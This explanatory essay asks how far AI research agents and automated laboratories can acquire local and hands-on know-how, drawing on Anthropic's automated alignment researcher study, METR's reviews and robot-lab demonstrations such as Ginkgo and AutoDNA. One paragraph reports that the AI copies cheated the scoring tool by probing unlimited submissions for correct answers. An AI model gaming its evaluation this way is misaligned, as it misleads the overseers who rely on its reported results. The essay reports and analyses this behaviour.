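Two of the researchers spent seven days adjusting four existing methods and reached 0.23, while the nine copies reached 0.97. The copies used a total of 800 hours of work and about $18,000 in computing and model fees, or $22 an hour. The comparison was uneven, because two people working eight-hour days for seven days would put in only 112 hours.

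The copies began with much of the local knowledge they needed. Wen and colleagues gave them working code for training and running the models, their own versions of the earlier methods, and a tool that returned a score for any set of predictions. They had prepared the data carefully and chosen models small enough that each training run took less than two hours. A new human researcher might spend weeks getting such a system to work. The researchers did this work once for all nine copies, which is how recording a project saves time in the formula for expert hours.

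The researchers also gave each copy a different, deliberately vague starting direction. One was to try interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, and another was to think about giving some training examples more weight than others. When the researchers ran nine copies without separate directions, the copies soon settled on a few similar ideas, as one would expect from workers with the same model weights. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, says that these copies made much less progress than those with separate directions, though they still scored almost three times as high as the human researchers.

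More detailed instructions made the copies perform worse. In early trials, the researchers prescribed a fixed sequence of steps, from proposing an idea to analysing the results, and the copies ran full experiments before testing whether an idea's basic assumption was true. Without the sequence, they designed quick, small tests first. Having Claude draw up a long list of specific ideas in advance also worked badly. These findings come from smaller development runs, but they suggest that a good briefing for AI researchers describes the equipment and lets them choose the method.

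Each copy worked in its own isolated environment. The copies posted findings to a shared forum and uploaded their code to common storage, so a copy could build on another's result without repeating it. The researchers compared three ways of sharing findings: letting copies search a database by keyword, letting them ask a remote search tool, and giving each copy every finding as files in its own environment. The third worked best, because a copy could browse the files and find results it would not have thought to search for.

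The study has no run in which the copies worked without sharing, so it doesn't show how much of the 0.97 came from pooling what they learned. However, later copies could read about every failed experiment in earlier copies' logs, whereas scientists seldom publish their failures.

The copies cheated in ways the researchers had not predicted. The scoring tool accepted unlimited submissions, so a copy could find the correct answer to a test question by changing its own answer and checking whether the score rose. On a set of mathematics questions, one copy found that the most common answer was usually right and ignored the teacher. Anthropic says the researchers detected and disqualified such entries. But copies that didn't cheat could still keep adjusting their methods to the test, so the winning method would probably score below 0.97 on new data.

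Wen and colleagues therefore tried the two methods they had picked on different kinds of task. The best method scored 0.94 on checking mathematics and 0.47 on checking code, where the best human-tuned method had scored about half as much. The second method scored 0.75 on mathematics but worsened results on code.

They also tried one idea on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training systems. It raised the score by half a point, which is too small to distinguish from chance. Anthropic calls this the copies' most effective method in its summary, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78, so nobody has reported a production test of the method that scored 0.97. The idea relied on the strong model clearly preferring one reply over another, and its preferences were too weak on the production data. The researchers suspect that their way of eliciting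 those preferences was too crude.

They also concede that the copies tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they work on. In five days the copies had become experts on two small models and one set of chatbot replies, and much of what they learned was specific to those models and replies. This expertise transferred partly to new data on the same small models, but in the one trial so far it did not transfer measurably to the company's real system. Copies that have learned a simplified version of a problem may therefore still have to learn the real one.

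### Mathematics and the Bun port

Some research, such as work on open problems in mathematics, needs almost no onboarding, because the problem usually comes with everything a solver needs beyond general training in the subject. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts in which an unreleased model solved or made progress on 372 problems, Retraction Watch reported that month. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the company had tried the model on about 4,000 problems and mostly used a single prompt, which left little opportunity to pass on unwritten knowledge. The model made no reported progress on about nine in ten of the problems, so the work was hard even without onboarding.

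Translating existing software is a different case, because a large program contains a lot of local knowledge. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Jarred Sumner describes moving Bun, a program for running JavaScript code, from one programming language to another. Bun had about 535,000 lines of code, and the job took 11 days with one engineer supervising Claude. The old code specified what the new code had to do, including details that nobody had documented. A copy that was unsure how Bun should behave could in principle run the old version to find out, so it needed very little knowledge that existed only in somebody's head.

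Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives similar examples. The company says the models helped its engineers with software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. It also says they formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, which means they wrote it in a language that lets a computer check every step. Mathematicians had already published the proof, so once again the source material was complete.

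Another explanation for these successes is that the results are easy to check. A proof checker accepts or rejects each step, and engineers can compare a translated program with the original. Fast, reliable checks let a copy fail many times and keep the attempt that works. In ordinary research, a copy may not learn of a mistake until a colleague notices it. Most tasks with complete instructions also have a clear test of success, so it is hard to tell from the published cases which advantage matters more.

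A few cases partly separate the two. The outside test of Mythos Preview required little local knowledge and had a clear measure of success, but the model still missed one insight because it lacked judgement. The nine copies' method also had a clear measure of success in its production trial, but it failed because the setting was different. In the November exercise, the teams worked on scientific problems that did not depend on one laboratory's code or habits, but they could not test their ideas quickly, and the model's judgement was poor.

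Together these cases suggest that easy checking can replace much local knowledge. An agent that can run a project's tests will learn many of its conventions by breaking them and seeing the tests fail. This works only for conventions that a test covers, and only as quickly as the tests run. OpenAI's Codex team seems to have understood this when it turned its rules into linters. Anthropic's engineers were also most willing to delegate tasks whose results they could easily verify.

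### Output and the pace of research

AI companies' figures suggest large gains in programming from using AI copies, which one might not expect if a lack of local knowledge were holding the copies back severely. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code Anthropic added to its production systems. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the company's engineers now release eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average between 2021 and 2025.

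Neither figure measures research. Code is easy to produce in quantity, and some of it may need cleaning up later, as OpenAI's did. Anthropic's technical staff reported that, on average, Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic estimated that this gain would less than double its overall pace of progress, because researchers also need computing power to test ideas at large scale. It thought that doubling the pace would take a productivity gain roughly ten times as large.

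Anthropic also followed up early claims that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions by itself. Each contribution was real, but smaller than it first seemed or different in kind. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Two months later, in the Mythos 5 card, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up engineering execution more than research judgement. This may be because people still supply the local knowledge about what is worth doing, or because the models' judgement is generally weak.

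METR has twice examined how Anthropic uses such evidence. In February 2026 Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate research and development. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because the model had passed most of the tests. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the survey was weak evidence because it was small, its questions were too coarse, and METR's earlier work had shown that people misjudge AI's effect on their own productivity. The 18-person survey on Mythos Preview was also small and relied on employees' own judgement.

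METR carried out the second, much more thorough examination between August and October 2026. Its team spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI assistance. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when the team included other companies' models.

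This is stronger evidence than any staff survey that copies can do useful work inside a real research organisation with its unwritten habits. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year, which weighs against the view that a new onboarding lag will cancel out the benefit of copying.

But Anthropic may have already done much of the onboarding. Its engineers had been writing memory files, skills and instructions for Claude for more than a year, and they work beside the agents and correct them. A university laboratory that had just started using the same model would have none of this. METR's estimate also rests largely on tasks with clear answers, so it is weaker evidence about research in which missing context is hardest to detect.

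Outsiders can't check whether local knowledge appeared among the possible bottlenecks because Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the public version, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence the team had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. METR adds that much of this evidence could be interpreted in more than one way.

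Anthropic also has conflicting interests. It sells AI agents, so it benefits from reports that they do valuable work. But its safety policy requires it to decide whether its models have reached a threshold for automating research, and examples of their failures support a decision that they haven't. The eight failures in the table come from documents arguing that the models haven't reached it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models in July were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz rejects Anthropic's later decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed it.

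## Hands-on laboratory know-how

Almost everything Anthropic's and OpenAI's agents need to work is on a computer. In a biology or chemistry laboratory, copying a model doesn't provide more incubators, samples or people to handle them. An AI copy there has to advise the people who do the physical work or control robots that do it.

### Scientists on AI at the bench

In *Beyond the Desk*, Hou, Cheng and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 scientists who do physical work in laboratories or in the field. Their work included nuclear fusion, cell biology, brain surgery on rats and the study of primates. Seven were students, and the group's experience ranged from two to 28 years. Most used AI for desk work such as programming, but only four gave examples of using it for hands-on work.

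One was a biochemist whose experiments move through several rooms in a fixed order. She said AI could draft small parts of a plan but not a whole experiment, because it "cannot connect the different [lab] stations" and lacks information about the timeline. This is local knowledge, but much of it sounds relational in Collins's sense, because someone could draw a floor plan, list how long each step takes and give both to the model. Hou and colleagues didn't test whether that would help. An AI may also be able to work out a laboratory's layout itself. DeepTech深科技's *多伦多大学团队提出“自建实验室* (2026) reports that a University of Toronto team's AI built a digital twin, a computer model of a real laboratory, and then completed a real chemistry experiment.

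Other knowledge is harder to hand over. A robotics student couldn't find the words to tell ChatGPT how a faulty robot was moving. A primate researcher can tell about 15 chimpanzees apart by sight, which he says other people can't do. A neuroengineer's workplace considered using AI to place fragile tissue samples under a microscope but decided to leave the job to people. The neuroengineer pointed out that some tasks come up only once, so it isn't worth training a machine for them. Patel made much the same argument about one laboratory's slides.

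The interviewees also admitted that laboratories record their knowledge poorly. Some kept shelves of binders that people seldom read, and a fusion scientist said his field had a lot of "tribal knowledge". The biochemist wanted an AI that would note her mistakes and warn the next person who reached the same step. Every copy of the AI could read such notes, but something has to observe the mistake first, which is difficult in some rooms. One fusion laboratory bans phones, laptops and even paper notebooks because they could contaminate its materials. A neuroscientist keeps phones and laptops out of the experiment room because their signals may disturb his electrodes.

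The same neuroscientist explained why he wouldn't rely on AI advice during surgery. His group spends six months training the rats and three months building the implants, and an operation can last 16 hours. If bad advice kills the rat, all that work is lost, whereas a programming agent that makes a mistake can try again.

These interviews are good evidence about where laboratories keep their knowledge, but weak evidence about whether AI could learn it. Most interviewees had chatbots in mind, not systems with cameras or robot arms. They were probably more open to AI than scientists in general, and the researchers heard them describe their work but did not watch them do it.

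### Beginners with and without AI advice

Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, tested whether AI advice makes a measurable difference to how novices perform in biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The researchers ran the trial because of concern that AI could help untrained people misuse biology, but it also shows how much hands-on laboratory skill people can learn from a model on a screen. Earlier public studies of this kind had ten participants or fewer.

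Between June and August 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, worked on five biology tasks for up to 39 four-hour sessions. All of them could search the internet and watch videos. The researchers also gave 77 of them, chosen at random, access to the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The participants received safety training, but nobody taught them how to do the tasks or use the equipment.

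The main measure was how many people completed a set of three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The researchers had planned for about 40 per cent with AI and 19 per cent without it. With so few successes, the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so it can't rule out a useful benefit.

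AI seemed to help most with keeping cells alive and growing. In the AI group 68.8 per cent succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7 per cent of the AI group and 62.5 per cent of the others succeeded, which was a significant difference. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. After the trial, the researchers combined the results from all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95 per cent interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have reduced the success rate by about a quarter, more than doubled it, or had an effect somewhere in between.

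More than half of the beginners in the group without AI learned to grow cells within eight weeks, with no teacher. The researchers had expected this to be hard because people traditionally learn sterile technique, and how to judge cells by eye, from a mentor. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. A video can show what an expert's hands do, so recordings may supply some of what the laser builders got by visiting one another. But no videos exist for a new apparatus, while there are plenty for a common technique like cell culture.

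A lack of hands-on know-how doesn't fully explain why AI helped so little. The models often gave wrong answers on a DNA sequence analysis task, which depends mostly on general training. They also had limited information about the bench work, because 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded a picture. However, people who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells.

AI helped beginners more on biology tasks done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to AI raised beginners' accuracy from about 5 per cent to more than 17 per cent. The two studies used different tasks and scoring, so physical handling may account for only part of the difference in benefit.

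Neither study covers trained technicians, who matter most for a research surge because a growing laboratory would usually hire them. They already know how to use a pipette and would recognise some bad advice, so they would need help mainly with the laboratory's own equipment and habits. Hong and colleagues tested people who lacked both general training and local knowledge, and AI companies have since replaced the models used in that study.

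### Turning handling into instructions

Using robots can avoid the need to teach manual skills. When one technician learns to measure out a liquid that is hard to handle, other technicians don't gain the skill. A robot follows a stored program, which engineers can inspect, correct and copy. Once the program works, any AI copy with access to the robot can use it.

OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company, tried this on a method of making proteins in a mixture of cell contents instead of in living cells. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues describe connecting GPT-5 to Ginkgo's automated laboratory in Boston. GPT-5 designed mixtures for plates with 384 small wells. A program rejected any design that broke the rules, for example by using an ingredient the laboratory didn't have. Other software turned the accepted designs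 into robot instructions, and robot arms and a track moved the plates between instruments. GPT-5 then received the measurements and designed the next round.

After six rounds, 480 plates and six months, the best mixture made protein for $422 a gram, 40 per cent less than the previous record of $698, set by Michael Jewett's laboratory at Stanford. Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* quotes Jewett calling the result "a pretty big deal". Smith and colleagues compared their costs with his laboratory's published figures, and they optimised the mixture for only one protein. When they tried one of their mixtures on 12 other proteins, a standard test showed visible amounts of six of them.

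GPT-5 did not have to learn how to operate the robots, because Ginkgo's staff wrote all the robot programs and GPT-5 only chose what went into the wells. The staff had done much of the onboarding in advance, as Wen and colleagues did when they gave nine copies of Claude a working experimental system.

The staff also used the checking program to record lessons. GPT-5 once exceeded the total volume allowed in each well, so they added a rule to reject that mistake. The rule works like OpenAI's linters. The staff found only one other badly flawed plate, on which a unit-conversion error had left out nearly all the ingredients.

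The strongest result from outside the AI companies is AutoDNA, which a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University published in Nature in November 2026. Its agents write the code that controls the lab instruments. According to 网易科技's *刚刚，上海交大AI原生实验室AutoDNA登上Nature* (2026), software reads the instruments' manuals and turns each machine's functions into simple operations, such as "transfer" or "mix" for a pipetting machine, with plain-language descriptions. The agents combine these operations into an experiment and test their code in a simulation. In one case the simulation caught code that would have taken a reading before the sample was in the instrument.

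In its longest demonstration, AutoDNA stored digital data in 78 strands of DNA and read the data back without error, performing 11,382 machine operations over 203.5 hours, or nearly one a minute. In another test, it improved a method of making DNA until the yield matched the published results of human experts. Chalmers' *Från hypotes och experiment till nya upptäckter* (2026) describes another group's robot scientist, Eve, which now uses language models to propose experiments on yeast and evaluate the results.

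Once AutoDNA's software has read an instrument's manual, all its agents can use the instrument. Moving the system to another laboratory is harder. James Zou, a Stanford researcher who wrote a commentary on the work, warns that manufacturers use different programming interfaces. Without a common standard, he argues, each automated laboratory could become its own engineering project.

Matching equipment matters for the experiments as well as the software, because a copied recipe can give very different results in a different container. The cheapest mixture in the Ginkgo study produced 3.04 grams of protein per litre in small tubes but only 0.29 in the plates the robots used, probably because less oxygen reached the mixture in the plates.

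Labs also often automate a step by changing it until a machine can do it, rather than by giving the machine a technician's skill. Ginkgo's staff diluted some solutions because the dispensing machine couldn't measure them accurately. At the A-Lab, an automated materials laboratory in Berkeley, researchers had to attach a fake finger to one machine so that the robots could start it. Such changes are worth the effort for a step that a robot will repeat thousands of times, but probably not for the neuroscientist's rat surgery.

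### Jobs left to people

Automation reduces the tacit knowledge that a laboratory's users need, but it still depends on other people's expertise, as Turner (2026) points out about AutoDNA in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*. A scientist who types in a request may never meet those people. The table compares AutoDNA and Ginkgo with the A-Lab and a Google research prototype that tests newly designed molecules.

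| Laboratory | What AI and robots did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Ginkgo | Designed, ran and measured the mixtures | Wrote the robot programs, prepared and loaded materials, improved the process |
| AutoDNA | Planned experiments, wrote the instrument code and ran it | Built the laboratory, prepared and refilled supplies, cleared waste, fixed some faults, interpreted some results |
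| Google's prototype | Designed molecules, ran tests and revised the designs | Reviewed designs and plans, supervised the robot |
| A-Lab | Made and tested materials day and night | Chose the direction of research, improved the machines, dealt with breakdowns, verified results |

Preparing materials took more judgement than the table suggests. In Ginkgo's first round, wells that should have given the same result sometimes differed by more than 40 per cent. GPT-5 detected this in the data and pointed it out in its notes, but staff had to examine the liquids to fix it. They tested the solutions by hand, changed some that were forming solids or dispensing badly, and brought the typical variation down to 17 per cent. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) acknowledges that laboratory work "still involves practical details that need experienced operators".

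Before the fourth round, the researchers gave GPT-5 much more information about what had happened in the laboratory, including records of dispensing errors and of real incubation times, which could run longer than planned when the robots were busy. The results improved sharply. But the researchers had also given GPT-5 web access, analysis tools and the previous record-holders' paper, and Ginkgo's staff had improved the DNA and the cell extract, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the laboratory information.

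Automated laboratories also still need people to handle breakdowns. Sisson (2026), in *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*, reports that the A-Lab works about 100 times as fast as a human researcher. If a rack jams or a sample spills at night, the robots stop and a graduate student gets an alert. The student can log in remotely, look through the laboratory's cameras and try to fix the problem. An AI copy could probably take over some of these night shifts, but it couldn't make repairs that have to be done by hand.

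*Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences* (2026) lists faults that can ruin a well-planned experiment without stopping the machines, including contamination, gradual drift and sample mix-ups. These are harder to notice than a jammed rack, since a contaminated sample can still produce a plausible number. A person at the bench might notice an odd colour or smell without planning to check for it, while an automated system can detect only what its sensors measure.

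Google's prototype reduces this risk by keeping detailed records. *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试* (张, 2026) reports that the prototype's software, VERID, maintains a digital twin of the bench that tracks the robot arm, the liquid in each well and the remaining supplies. It also saves video and a log of every run, which a later copy could use to investigate a failure. But records don't guarantee a correct conclusion. In one round of tests, the system seemed to have found a better molecule, but a comparison with control samples showed that the molecule wasn't recognising its target.

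The A-Lab had a more public problem with interpretation. In 2023 its researchers reported in Nature that it had made dozens of new materials within days. The journal published a correction after outside scientists questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims.

The physicist Xiao-Liang Qi is more optimistic about copying craft, arguing in *The Agentification of Scientific Research* (2026) that language models make human know-how reproducible on a large scale for the first time. Agents that operate instruments would also learn from failed trials and odd machine behaviour, which papers usually leave out. Qi suggests that scientists publish an agent with each paper, so that readers can ask why the team chose a particular method. Such an agent could have answered the American laser builders' question about tolerances without a telephone call, provided that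 someone had recorded the answer.

The automated laboratories support Qi's argument for work that already passes through software. They support it much less for the jobs in the right-hand column of the table, because a robot's log doesn't record how a technician diagnosed a bad solution. Cameras and better sensors could capture more of this, but the demonstrations don't show that an AI can learn the technician's job from the recordings.

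The demonstrations are also successes that their developers chose to publish, in laboratories built for robots and on tasks that robots can repeat. The scientists who doubted AI in the interviews often do delicate or one-off work in rooms designed for people, so both groups could be right about their own laboratories. A fairer test would have AI instances direct the technicians of an established laboratory. Some instances would have a year of the laboratory's logs and video, others would have only its written procedures, and the staff would count how often they had to correct each instance.

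### How far this applies to AI research

Most AI experiments run on computers, so researchers seldom need manual skill or a trained eye. A training run is already a program, so nobody has to do the equivalent of writing Ginkgo's robot instructions or fitting a fake finger. A colleague or an AI copy can start with an exact duplicate of a working experiment. People still have to build data centres and replace broken hardware, but the AI copies doing the research don't need those skills. Research on robots and new computer chips is an exception because it involves its own physical equipment.

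Slow feedback is a more general problem. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts mathematics and programming with biomedical research, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. AI research includes both fast and slow experiments. Wen and colleagues' small models trained quickly, but training a leading model takes far longer and ties up a large share of a company's computers.

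Adding copies doesn't shorten that wait or change most of an experiment's cost. Smith and colleagues note that in automated laboratories, most of the money goes on materials, not staff. In AI research, the corresponding expense is computing power, and the copies use some of it.

AI experiments can also go wrong without warning. If someone mislabels the training data, the program may finish normally and produce a believable score, just as a contaminated sample can produce a believable result. But an AI researcher who suspects a mistake can usually check the saved data and code and run the experiment again from the same starting point, while a biologist often can't because the original cells have died or changed.
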